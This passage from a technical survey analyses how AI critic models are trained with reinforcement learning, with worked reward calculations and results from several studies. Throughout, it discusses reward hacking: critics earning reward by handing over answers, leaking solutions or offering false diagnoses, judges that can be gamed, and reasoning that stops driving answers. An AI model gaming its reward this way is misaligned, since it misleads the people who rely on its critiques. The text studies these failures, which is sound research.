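For critics, the matching condition is that the reviser succeeds more often after true diagnoses than after other critiques, on average. The worked example fails this condition because the reviser succeeds after 45% of true diagnoses and 59% of other critiques. Without the critique that states the answer, the condition holds at first, at 45% against 40%. But training also replaces "check your work again" with the false diagnosis. Once the false diagnosis makes up more than three quarters of the remaining alternatives to a true diagnosis, their average success rate passes 45% and the condition fails. In this example, the alternatives therefore succeed more often as training continues, whereas Wen and colleagues expect incorrect reasoning to succeed less often.

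Rewarding a model only for its answers does not reliably improve its written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, rewarding only its answers. On 19 tasks, the answer came to depend less on the written reasoning. On 17, it became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), similar training raised accuracy, but the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning did not change. These findings apply only partly to critics, because a model can answer without using its own reasoning, whereas a critic can affect the score only through its text. The closest parallel is a reviser that improves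 while ignoring the critique.

Training should favor true diagnoses most when the reviser can act on them but rarely finds the mistake alone, and when the critic already writes many of them. The second condition matters because reinforcement learning can strengthen only critiques that the critic tries. Yu and colleagues found that a little supervised training on good reasoning raised both of their measures, which then kept rising during reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues' supervised stage, which used hints from real test results, may do the same for critiques. The critic in *RefCritic* could locate wrong steps, which also fits this view, though it earned reward for correct verdicts as well.

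### When the critic cannot solve the problem

A critic can give the reviser the right answer only if it knows it. Suppose the critic's own answer is right with probability s, and the reviser succeeds 97% of the time when given a right answer and never when given a wrong one. Handing over the answer then succeeds 0.97 × s of the time, which beats the 45% for an accurate diagnosis only if s is above about 46%. On CodeContests, the model that became the CTRL critic solved 7.88% of problems at its first attempt, so handing over whole solutions would rarely have earned reward. The 46% threshold is much easier to reach on the short tasks that Polezhaev and colleagues warned about.

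However, a critic that can't solve a problem may also struggle to diagnose a wrong answer to it. If only half of its diagnoses are accurate, and the inaccurate ones lead to success 15% of the time, its diagnoses succeed 30% of the time overall, which is no better than "Check your work again." Blanket advice and special wording also don't require the critic to solve anything. A weak critic is therefore a safeguard only if it is much better at finding faults than at producing solutions, and even then mainly against handover.

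### What a KL penalty can prevent

In the simplest form of the objective, the best critic under a KL penalty has an exact formula, which Aouad and colleagues give for policies in general:

Q*(c) = Q₀(c) × exp(V(c) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Q₀ is the starting critic, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each critique's starting probability by a factor that depends only on the critique's success rate. The table applies the formula to the worked example, with invented starting probabilities and rounded results.

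| Critique | Start | Strong penalty (β = 0.5) | Weaker penalty (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate diagnosis | 60% | 63% | 23% |
| Answer stated | 1% | 3% | 69% |
| "Check your work again." | 29% | 23% | 2% |
| False diagnosis, full rewrite | 10% | 12% | 6% |
| Average success rate | 42% | 44% | 81% |

The strong penalty keeps handover rare but leaves the success rate almost unchanged. The weaker penalty allows a large improvement, but most of it comes from handover. The weaker penalty does keep the accurate diagnosis much more likely than the false one, whose success rate is only five points higher. A KL penalty can therefore protect true diagnoses against exploits that are rare at first and earn only slightly more reward. When an exploit earns much more reward, the penalty has to be so strong that the critic learns little.

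Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the score from the large reward model at a given KL. They also note that a very small, well-aimed change can substantially alter a model's behavior while barely increasing KL. For a critic, that change might be one added sentence that contains the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO raises the probability of success above the reference model's. Developers want this from training, but the proof covers success by any route, including handover.

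## Does a better revision show that the critique helped?

Because a reviser can improve just by trying again, or fail to act on a sound critique, the score of a revision doesn't show how much the critique helped. This is the attribution problem. If V(c) is again the reviser's chance of success after critique c, the effect of the critique is

effect of c = V(c) − V(no critique)

Here V(no critique) is the chance of success when the reviser receives only a request to revise. In the counting example, the reviser succeeded 45% of the time after the accurate diagnosis. If it would succeed 30% of the time without a critique, the diagnosis added only 15 percentage points. To measure this effect, researchers have to run the same reviser many times with and without the critique.

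Leaving out the subtraction does little harm in training, because it would lower the reward for every critique of the same answer by the same amount. When Polezhaev and colleagues tried the subtraction, the critic improved early but later fell behind one trained on plain success, though they compared single runs on only 20 tasks. Scoring each critique by five continuations instead of one gave similar final results.

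A second try can succeed by luck, which biases any comparison between first answers and revisions, and testing on more problems doesn't remove the bias. A fair test of CTRL's critic, for instance, compares the pass rate of revisions made with its feedback to that of revisions made with the untrained critic's feedback, not to that of the first answers.

### How much another try is worth

In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues measured how much retrying helps, using thirteen open models of 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. The tasks were olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), competitive programming (Codeforces), language puzzles (BBEH Linguini) and grid puzzles (ARC-AGI1). They paired every model as reviser with every model as critic, including itself, for 169 pairs per task. The reviser had up to ten attempts, and a checker ended the loop at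 the first correct answer. In the main runs, the critics did not have the correct answer and were instructed not to reveal the final answer.

The table shows how many percentage points the revisers gained on average between the first attempt and the tenth. With "own feedback", the same model wrote both the critique and the revision.

| Task | No feedback | Own feedback | Average critic | Best critic |
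|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 27.2 | 35.1 |
| BBEH Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 10.7 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 23.1 |

On Omni-MATH, retrying without feedback produced 56% of the gain that revisers made with their best critic. On the other tasks it produced between 43% and 51%.

The effect of a model's own feedback varied widely. On Omni-MATH, six of the thirteen models gained less with their own feedback than with none. GPT-OSS-120B gained 6.6 points with its own feedback and 14.3 without any, and its best critic raised the gain only to 15.0. But Qwen3.5-9B gained 53.1 points with its own feedback and 24.6 without. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), however, reports that a separate self-critique stage improved revisions in most settings, by more than the extra text alone would explain.

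The figures for retrying are probably higher than an ordinary user would see. The checker stopped the loop at the first success, so the reviser could never spoil a correct answer, and each new request implied that the last answer was wrong. The figures for the best critic are also somewhat too high, because Cupiał and colleagues picked that critic for each reviser after seeing the results. If thirteen equally good critics differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of two points, the best would score about 3.3 points above average. The average-critic column avoids this problem, and its Omni-MATH figure is 7.6 points higher than the figure for retrying alone.

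The ARC-AGI1 row is less reliable than the others. One model, Gemma4-31B, solved 10.5% of the puzzles on its first attempt in the no-feedback runs and 53.3% in the runs with its own feedback. Feedback can't explain that difference, since the model had not yet received any.

Gains depended more on the reviser than on the critic. The reviser alone accounted for 80% to 96% of the variation in gains between pairs, depending on the task, while the critic alone accounted for 1% to 13%. These shares partly reflect the range of models, since the smallest revisers solved almost nothing with any critic. Even so, the gap in a reviser's final accuracy between its best and worst critic averaged about 16 points on both Omni-MATH and Codeforces. A better critic can therefore help a frozen reviser substantially, but gains measured with different revisers are weak evidence of which critic is better. Skill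 at the task only weakly predicted skill as a critic. When two critics on Omni-MATH differed in how many problems they could solve themselves, the weaker solver was the more helpful critic 41% of the time.

The critics may have helped partly by giving away the solution. Cupiał and colleagues used a judge model to look for messages that leaked information that made the problem trivial. They checked two tasks, Omni-MATH and BBEH Linguini, with one reviser, and found leaks in at most 5% of any critic's messages. But a reviser could receive up to nine messages about one problem. If each message had an independent 5% chance of containing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in nine messages would be 37%.

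The audit did not cover ARC-AGI1, where the paper's example of useful feedback nearly hands over the answer. The critic gave the correct rotation for each of the four parts of the pattern, so the reviser only had to draw the grid. None of these critics had learned from end-task reward in the experiment, so the leak rates are weak evidence of what that reward encourages (see "Do critics learn to hand over the answer?").

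### When good advice fails

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested revisers with nearly ideal feedback. GPT-4.1 mini commented on each wrong attempt after seeing the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. A filter hid the final answer if it appeared in the comment. After ten rounds, the revisers were still less accurate than they would have been if they had used all the feedback correctly. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models fell 15% to 25% short.

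To find out why, Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the task and version, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these failures to the reviser failing to incorporate clear and accurate feedback. Newer models may be better at using feedback. Detailed feedback still helped, however. On AIME 2024, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% with it, about 27 points more than when the only feedback was "The answer is wrong!"

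Seeing a wrong answer again can make it harder for a model to correct. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that six small models that call software tools all became more likely to repeat a failed call once the call and its error message were in the transcript. When the models always chose the most probable next word, they repeated the failed call exactly on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the text of the call, and little from the error message. A critique that quotes the faulty line might have a similar effect on a weak reviser.

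The reviser may also be unable to make the changes a critique suggests. Kim and colleagues compared small and large models as critics and as revisers on 1,000 writing tasks, without training any of them. Replacing a small critic with a larger one raised a judge model's rating of the critiques by 0.10 to 0.33 on a ten-point scale, but the revised text improved by only 0.02 to 0.15 more. Giving the same critiques to a larger reviser increased the improvement by 0.31 to 0.56.

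One task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters and conflict. An 8-billion-parameter critic proposed a few local changes, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor a stronger role, and the reviser made most of them. A 32-billion-parameter critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue, but the reviser adopted only scattered parts of it. The judge rated the larger critic's feedback higher than the smaller critic's (9.00 against 8.33), but gave its revision a lower score for following the feedback (3.50 against 8.75).

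End-task reward would tend to favor the smaller request in a case like this. That makes sense if the aim is a better story from this reviser, but a human editor might have learned more from the ambitious critique.

### A reward that checks the link

Kim and colleagues designed a reward to give the critic credit only for improvements that its advice brought about. They call it TAISCORE, for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the task, the first answer, the critique and the revision together. It then rates four things from 1 to 10:

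- whether the critique is faithful to the answer, specific, important and actionable
- whether the revision follows the critique
- whether the revision improves the aspect that the critique targeted
- whether both the critique and the revision stay true to the task

After giving these four ratings, the judge gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and only this score is used as the reward. It is not calculated from the ratings by a formula. The ratings are meant to prepare the judge for the final decision.

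Suppose a critique says a story's ending is too abrupt, and the reviser leaves the ending alone but improves the dialogue. A judge that compares only the two versions would prefer the revision, and the critique would earn full credit. The TAISCORE judge has instructions to score this case low, because the improvement is unrelated to the critique.

However, TAISCORE solves only half of the attribution problem, because a correct critique also gets a low score if the reviser ignores it or can't carry it out. Kim and colleagues intend this, since they want a critic suited to a particular reviser, but it means that TAISCORE doesn't measure a critique's correctness independently of the reviser.

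To test the reward, they trained three critics from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The first learned from TAISCORE. The second learned from the outcome alone, with a reward of 1 if a judge preferred the revision to the first draft, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The third learned from ratings of the critique alone. Another copy of the model then used various kinds of feedback to revise its own drafts from WritingBench, a writing benchmark. The first drafts averaged 72.33.

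| Feedback to the reviser | Gain over first drafts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| The same generic critique for every draft | 1.01 |
| TAISCORE critic's critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B critic | 1.49 |
| Critic trained on critique quality alone | 1.90 |
| Critic trained on outcome alone | 2.11 |
| TAISCORE critic's critique of this draft | 2.78 |

The generic critique, which asked for improvements in qualities such as correctness and clarity, did no better than asking for a revision without any critique. Critiques written for other drafts did worse than no critique, presumably because some of their advice didn't fit. With the critique written for the draft, the gain was 1.77 points above the best of these controls. This is good evidence that the content of the feedback matters and has to fit the draft.

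However, this doesn't show that the critiques described real faults. A critique that supplied a finished paragraph, or invented a fault specific to the draft, would also stop working when attached to another draft. Kim and colleagues also ran this swap only with the TAISCORE critic. The critic trained on outcome alone added 1.14 points to what the reviser gained without a critique, and some of that could come from advice that suits almost any draft. Swapping its critiques too would take little work and would show how far end-task reward alone teaches a critic to respond to the particular answer it is critiquing.

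Rewarding the outcome alone worked fairly well by this measure. It achieved about three quarters of TAISCORE's gain and slightly outperformed rewarding critiques that look good on their own.

### When the reviser learns too

Kim and colleagues then used the critiques to train the reviser. For each critic, they collected 6,000 pairs, each with a first draft and a revision that a judge preferred. They trained the reviser on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one. The reviser learns to write something closer to the revision on its first attempt, without a critic.

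After this training, the WritingBench score was 75.96 with the TAISCORE critic and 75.63 with the critic trained on outcome alone. The gap was much larger on a creative-writing part of another benchmark, HelloBench, where the scores were 53.78 and 45.14 respectively. The reported standard deviations on WritingBench are around 0.1, but they only measure variation across three sets of answers from the same trained model. Scores could vary more if the whole training were repeated, so the 0.33-point lead on WritingBench is weak evidence that TAISCORE is the better reward.

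The order of the other critics also changed. The untrained gpt-oss-120B critic's feedback had been less useful for direct revision than that of the critic trained on critique quality, but it led to a higher final score (75.41 versus 75.18). This may be because DPO used only revisions that a judge preferred to the first draft, so critiques that failed to produce a better revision did not count against the critic.

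This procedure also produced the earlier results on matching, in which the reviser gained 3.63 points with the critic trained for it and at most 2.75 with critics trained for other models. All three critics started from the same model and had the same amount of training, so the differences probably come from which reviser each was trained with. The reviser gained 3.08 points with the untrained gpt-oss-120B, a much larger critic, more than with either of the small critics trained for other models.

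Finally, Kim and colleagues alternated between training the critic and training the reviser for three rounds, using the same total amount of data. This raised the score from 75.96 to 76.72, which they attribute to the critic adapting to the changing reviser. But the reviser also learned from fresh drafts in each round, instead of learning from its original drafts all at once, and this might have helped even if the critic had stayed the same. Running three rounds with a fixed critic would separate the two explanations (see "What changes when critic and reviser learn together, or are one model?").

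### What a judge model can miss

TAISCORE is only as reliable as its judge. To check the judge, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 critiques and revisions under the same instructions. When both judges had a preference between two critiques of the same draft, they chose the same one 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Three human annotators also compared final answers to 50 writing prompts without knowing which model wrote them. By majority vote, they preferred the reviser trained with TAISCORE's critic on 42 prompts and the original model on 3. They preferred the version trained in alternating rounds to the single-round version by 36 to 5. The annotators did not judge the critiques, so the evidence that the critiques targeted real weaknesses still comes from judge models.

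Judge models can share blind spots with the models they judge. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model plant faults, such as a reversed condition in a program, in answers to 500 difficult questions. Gemini 3 Flash then revised the answers, fixing 86.3% of the faults without feedback and 95.6% when feedback explained the correction.

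They next looked at the 205 cases in which the revision made with feedback fixed the fault and the one made without it didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, compared the two revisions without being told about the fault and preferred the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. A critic trained on these comparisons would often get no credit in the cases where the reviser needed help. In real conversations, Gemini preferred the corrected revision 34% of the time, though this figure is less certain because the automatic labels of whether a revision fixed the problem agreed poorly with a human check.

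The judge did better, at 80.9%, when the reviser was the much weaker Qwen3-8B. Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain that the faults this reviser missed were often easy for the judge to detect. Judge-based rewards may therefore work worst when a critic points out mistakes that the judge would also have missed.

The TAISCORE judge has an advantage here because it reads the critique, which can point it to the relevant change. In the planted-fault experiment, a judge that knew the right correction agreed well with human annotators about whether a revision had made it. But a false critique can also steer a judge, and the TAISCORE judge has no list of true faults to check the critique against (see "If the grader can be gamed, will the critic help game it?").

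### Controls that separate the explanations

A study of a trained critic should include several comparisons, all with the same reviser, first answers, number of attempts and stopping rule.

| Comparison condition | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Another attempt with no critique | the value of retrying |
| Only "the answer is wrong" | the value of the verdict |
| A generic critique of similar length | the effect of receiving any critique |
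| The critic's feedback on a different answer | whether the content has to fit this answer |
| Feedback from the same critic before training | the effect of training |
| The critique with any solution removed | the contribution of answer handover |

The verdict needs its own control because it can account for much of the benefit. In the planted-fault experiment, Qwen3-8B fixed 49.2% of the faults with no feedback, 59.5% when told only that there was a problem, 65.9% when told what the problem was, and 80.8% when told how to fix it. About a third of the full benefit therefore came from the verdict alone.

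A generic critique should also be as detailed as the real one. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) compared critiques about cause and effect with equally detailed critiques that lacked the causal content. GPT-4 Turbo recovered on 55.9% of the test cases with the causal critiques and 34.5% with the others. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 93.1% and 92.1%, so almost any structured critique was enough. Comparing against a generic critique may therefore reveal empty feedback with one reviser but show no difference with a stronger one.

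In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) used a stricter placebo. Two models wrote inputs for testing programs and were then told which faulty programs each input had exposed. The placebo kept the format, the length of the history and the overall counts, but matched inputs to faults at random. Compared with generating more inputs, real feedback lowered the detection rate by 6.11 points for one model and raised it by 2.73 points for the other. The placebo lowered it by 6.24 points and raised it by 3.23 points, respectively.

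Without the placebo, real feedback would have appeared to harm one model and help the other. In a later experiment on new tasks, real feedback beat the placebo by 1.99 and 0.28 points. Neither result established or ruled out a worthwhile benefit by the criteria Liang and colleagues had set beforehand.

When a critic advises an agent partway through a task, the timing of the advice can affect the agent's success rate. With the same critic and agent, Polezhaev and colleagues measured a success rate of 17.75% when the advice came at the third step and 30.88% when it came at the fourth. If the agent decides when to ask for help, the attempts with advice also differ from those without it in ways unrelated to the advice.

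Random assignment avoids this selection problem. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes an example with human revisers, in which organizers of a machine learning conference randomly chose about half of the peer reviews to receive AI feedback. A study of critics could also randomly choose which attempts receive a critique, then compare them with attempts that had reached the same point but received none.

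The test set should include correct first answers as well as wrong ones, and the reviser should have to revise both. If a checker stops the process whenever an answer is right, the test will miss cases where the critic would have led the reviser to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

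## Why do some critics learn to say "leave it" and others "change it"?

A critique can lead the reviser to fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one. A critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones therefore tends to settle on whichever general advice earns more reward. Xi and colleagues observed this in preliminary experiments for their method, Critique-RL.

They trained a critic based on Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a frozen reviser. The critic started with supervised training on critiques that had led to correct revisions. Xi and colleagues then tried three rewards for reinforcement learning:

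- correctness of the revision, which pays 1 if the revision is right and 0 otherwise
- change in correctness, which is the revision's score minus the first answer's score
- a weighted reward, which pays 1.0 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one, and 0 if the revision is wrong

Critics trained on correctness or on the change in correctness became too conservative. The reviser spoiled fewer right answers but was hardly better at fixing wrong ones. The weighted reward produced an aggressive critic, which led the reviser to fix more wrong answers but did not effectively reduce how many right ones it spoiled. Under each reward, the critic's verdicts became more accurate on either the right first answers or the wrong ones, and less accurate on the other group. A critic that simply approved more answers, or fewer, would show the same pattern.

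### Why rewarding the change makes no difference

GRPO cancels the first answer's score when it compares critiques within a group, so it treats the first two rewards alike. Without such a comparison, they are still equivalent on average. Call the score b. No critique can affect it, so subtracting it from the reward adds this term to the gradient:

−b × Σ_c Q(c | x, y′) × ∇ log Q(c | x, y′) = −b × ∇ Σ_c Q(c | x, y′) = −b × ∇1 = 0

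The critic's probabilities always add up to 1, so the extra term averages to zero. It can still add noise in a finite sample, but a baseline computed for each first answer removes that noise.

Xi and colleagues later compared the two rewards in the second stage of their finished method. On MATH, 48.6% of revisions were correct when they rewarded plain correctness and 48.2% when they rewarded the change in correctness. On AQuA, the figures were 56.7% and 53.9%. Xi and colleagues suggest that plain correctness did better because it matches the test measure most directly. But chance is a more likely explanation, since the two rewards have the same expected gradient and the larger gap, on AQuA, is only seven of 254 test questions.

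### What each reward pays for

The weighted reward changes what the critic should do, because it can favor "revise" even when "leave it" gives higher accuracy. Suppose 66% of first answers are right, as on GSM8K, and the critic gives the same advice every time. "Leave it" changes nothing. "Revise" keeps 85% of the right answers and repairs 20% of the wrong ones (these two rates are invented). Accuracy is then 66% after "leave it" and 0.66 × 0.85 + 0.34 × 0.20 = 62.9% after "revise". The weighted reward gives 0.2 for a right answer that stays right and 1 for a repaired one, so it averages 0.2 × 0.66 = 0.132 for "leave it" and 0.2 × 0.561 + 0.068 = 0.180 for "revise".

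| Reward | "Leave it" | "Revise" | Break-even chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the revision | 0.660 | 0.629 | 57% |
| Change in correctness | 0 | −0.031 | 57% |
| Weighted | 0.132 | 0.180 | 87% |

The last column applies to a critic that can estimate how likely a particular answer is to be right. If that probability is q, "revise" loses 0.15q by spoiling right answers and gains 0.20(1 − q) by repairing wrong ones. Under plain correctness, the loss and gain are equal at q = 57%. Under the weighted reward, a spoiled answer counts only a fifth as much as it does under plain correctness, so the critic should recommend revising unless it is at least 87% sure that the answer is right.

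A critic that always judged answers correctly would leave every right answer alone and ask for a revision of every wrong one. Accuracy would then be 66% + 0.34 × 20% = 72.8%. This is the better advice under all three rewards, so the weights affect the critic's choice only when it is unsure whether an answer is right.

The starting accuracy also matters. On MATH, the same model's first answers were right only 36.9% of the time. With the same invented rates, always revising would raise accuracy to 44.0%, so "revise" would be the better choice even on correctness alone. Xi and colleagues ran the preliminary experiments only on GSM8K, so the conservative habit might not appear on harder problems.

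The training algorithm can also cancel the weights. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group, so rewarding every success in a group with 0.2 instead of 1 leaves the advantages unchanged. If each group contains critiques of a single first answer, the weighted reward gives the same advantages as plain correctness. Critique-RL uses RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which subtracts the average reward of the other samples but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the weights keep their effect.

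Yang and colleagues showed that the size of rewards can steer an unsure critic even when only its verdicts are rewarded. Their standard reward was 0.7 for any correct verdict. When they gave 0.8 for recognizing a wrong answer and 0.6 for recognizing a right one, the critic became more selective about approving answers. Its approvals were more often correct, but it missed more of the right answers. Swapping the two rewards had the opposite effect.

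### Training the verdict first

In the worked example, perfect verdicts would add 6.8 percentage points to "leave it", so a critic has a reason to learn to judge answers. But the signal is weak, because rejecting a right answer lowers the chance of success by only 15 points and approving a wrong one by only 20. If the verdict itself were rewarded, the difference between a right and a wrong verdict would always be the full 100 points.

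Critique-RL adds such a reward in two stages. In Stage I, r_dis is 1 if the critic's verdict on the first answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, and training maximizes

average of r_dis − β × KL from the supervised critic

In Stage II, the reviser's success also counts:

average of (score of the revision + β₁ × r_dis) − β₂ × KL from the Stage I critic

The KL term now keeps the critic close to the version that learned to judge answers. Xi and colleagues give β₁ as 0.2 in their main text and 0.9 in an appendix. In the worked example, even 0.2 would at least double what the critic loses by giving a wrong verdict. Their sensitivity test covers only values between 0.88 and 0.92, where accuracy on GSM8K varied by 1.3 points.

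With the 3-billion-parameter model, Critique-RL led to correct revisions on MATH 48.60% of the time, compared with 46.14% for CTRL. Its verdicts were correct 82.80% of the time, compared with 69.29% for CTRL. On GSM8K, Critique-RL scored 75.89% on revisions and 87.44% on verdicts, while CTRL scored 70.58% and 76.71%. The difference between the methods was much larger for verdicts than for revisions, which makes sense because correctly rejecting an answer helps only if the reviser can then repair it.

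Xi and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method. The table gives percentages of correct revisions and correct verdicts.

| Version | MATH revisions | MATH verdicts | AQuA revisions | AQuA verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| Stage I only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Stage II only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Both, but no verdict reward or KL penalty in Stage II | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
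| Both, with the weighted reward in Stage II | 47.7 | 82.0 | 54.7 | 68.4 |

On AQuA, training the critic on end-task reward alone after Stage I lowered its verdict accuracy from 68.2% to 61.6%, and revisions got slightly worse. This is the most direct evidence that end-task reward can make a critic's judgment worse, although on MATH accuracy fell by only one point and revisions improved. The weighted reward did little harm when the critic had already learned to judge answers and was still rewarded for its verdicts. That fits the worked example, where the weights matter less as the critic becomes more certain.

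Xi and colleagues also paired 7-billion-parameter critics with a much larger reviser, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions not used in training. The reviser's first answers were right 21.38% of the time, so a critic that approved everything would also have been right 21.38% of the time. The CTRL critic's verdicts were right 21.13% of the time. Critique-RL's critic reached 46.63%, so it must have rejected at least 32% of the wrong answers. But the revised answers were right only 23.50% of the time with Critique-RL, compared with 21.50% with CTRL.

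The better verdicts did not make the advice less useful. When an external checker supplied the verdicts and the critics only had to give advice, Critique-RL still did better than the other methods. Xi and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate 600 Critique-RL critiques that had led to successful repairs, using the correct solutions as a reference. GPT-4o judged that 96.2% had the right verdict and 93.3% were high quality, so by its ratings, successful repairs rarely followed a poor critique. But the sample left out critiques that failed, and Xi and colleagues did not rate critiques from a critic trained on end-task reward alone, so the result doesn't show how much the verdict reward contributed.

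### Keeping the verdict reward balanced

A critic can also earn verdict reward by giving every answer the same verdict. If 66% of first answers are right, approving everything earns an average of 0.66. Yang and colleagues had the opposite imbalance, with mostly wrong answers in their training data. They fixed it by keeping one right and one wrong answer to each problem and dropping problems whose answers were all right or all wrong. With a 7-billion-parameter model, verdict accuracy averaged 78.6%, compared with 74.9% when they sampled answers at random.

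*RefCritic* describes a critic for mathematics that also trained on at most one right and one wrong answer per problem. Its reward combines the verdict with the result of the revision:

reward = (1 if the verdict is correct) + λ × (share of 8 revisions that are right, if the critic correctly rejected a wrong answer)

With λ = 1, correctly approving a right answer earns 1, correctly rejecting a wrong one earns between 1 and 2, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. This favors rejection somewhat. If the reviser repairs 20% of wrong answers, the critic should reject an answer when its chance of being right is below 1.2/2.2, or 55%. Even if the reviser repaired every wrong answer, the threshold would rise only to 67%.

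To save compute, training used λ = 0 for 600 steps and then λ = 1 for 300. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's accuracy was 14.4% at first and 21.2% after revision with the finished critic. With another critic, trained on verdict reward alone for the last 300 steps, accuracy after revision was 19.6%. Verdict reward and the supervised stage together accounted for about three quarters of the gain, partly because the reviser tried again only when the critic rejected its answer, so a correct answer that the critic approved stayed unchanged. With a stronger reasoning model as the reviser, moving to λ = 1 raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 55.1% to 56.3% but did not raise it on the two other benchmarks.

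However, high verdict accuracy can be misleading. Before reinforcement learning, *RefCritic*'s supervised critic had a verdict accuracy of 80.6% on answers to AIME 2025, but revisions made with its feedback were right only 15.0% of the time. The paper concludes that the critic's reasoning was shallow and its advice vague. But 85.6% of the first answers were wrong, so a critic that rejected every answer would have scored even higher if the test had the same proportion of wrong answers.

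Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, removed the incentive for blanket verdicts from the reward formula itself. Their critic reads the source code of a web page and predicts which of the listed requirements it meets. A browser test supplies the right verdicts. When a page meets some requirements and fails others, the verdict reward is

D = accuracy on failed requirements + accuracy on met requirements − 1

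A critic that approves everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and one that rejects everything also scores 0. The critic trained on D alone for 15 updates, then on the average improvement from three revisions plus 0.2 × D. Meng and colleagues compared this schedule with simpler rewards on two benchmarks, using a 9-billion-parameter model that wrote, criticized and revised the pages. The table gives scores for the revised pages.

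| Reward for critiques | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No critic, only writing and revising | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Verdicts alone | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Improvement alone | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Verdicts first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

On WebRise, training the critic on improvement alone scored lower than training without a critic, but on WebGen-Bench it scored higher than training on verdicts alone. The staged schedule scored highest on both benchmarks, which agrees with Critique-RL's results, though it beat training without a critic by only 1.5 points on WebRise. Because one model played all three roles, the critic's reward also affected how well that model wrote and revised pages, so these scores do not measure the critic by itself (see "What changes when critic and reviser learn together, or are one model?").

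### Rewarding the model that receives criticism

The model that receives criticism faces the same choice between keeping an answer and changing it. *ReCrit* (2026) trains that model on science questions, using fixed templates for the criticism. Its reward depends on whether the answer was right before and after:

| First answer | Answer after criticism | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | +1.0 |
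| right | right | +0.6 |
| wrong | wrong | −0.1 |
| right | wrong | −1.0 |

Spoiling a right answer therefore lowers the reward by 1.6, and repairing a wrong one raises it by 1.1. In the worked example, always leaving the answer alone would give an average reward of 0.362, and always revising would give 0.278. The break-even chance would be 48%, so this reward protects existing answers more than a reward for correctness alone does.

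Before training, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 repaired wrong answers on 2.78% of all questions after criticism and spoiled right answers on 2.68%. Rewarding only the final answer raised both rates, to 3.89% and 3.72%. With *ReCrit*'s main training, the model repaired 8.11% and spoiled 1.68%. Adding a second model to choose the final answer from the exchange raised these rates to 13.54% and 4.58%. Accuracy after criticism was 45.40% before training, 53.00% with *ReCrit*'s main training, and 55.59% when the second model was added.

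The paper attributes much of the improvement to separating the four cases. With that change, the net gain from criticism rose from 0.17 to 4.21 points before the authors calibrated the weights. But if all four weights were equal at that point, the reward would depend only on the final answer, with +1 for a right one and −1 for a wrong one. The improvement would then need another explanation, such as a difference in how the two versions generated their training attempts.

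The small penalty for staying wrong also had a less simple effect than the break-even calculation predicts. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased repairs from 3.48% to 5.09%. At 0.4, the model spoiled more right answers, as expected when the reward favors changing answers more strongly, but it also repaired far fewer wrong ones. *ReCrit* normalizes rewards across attempts at the same question, even when their first answers differ. Some attempts therefore score higher just because they began with a right answer. This adds noise that a separate baseline for each first answer would remove.

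### Large changes with few regressions

CTRL's own critic seems to contradict the idea that end-task reward makes critics either timid or reckless. Its reinforcement learning used no verdict reward, yet on CodeContests its feedback led to larger changes, more repairs and fewer regressions than the untrained model's criticism of its own programs.

Large changes and few regressions are compatible if the large changes are made to wrong programs, since rewriting a wrong program from scratch can't cause a regression. On CodeContests, 92% of the first programs were wrong, so the average size of a change mostly reflects changes to wrong programs. The hints in CTRL's supervised stage had encouraged this pattern, but the supervised critic still caused many regressions, so much of the protection for correct programs must have come from reinforcement learning.

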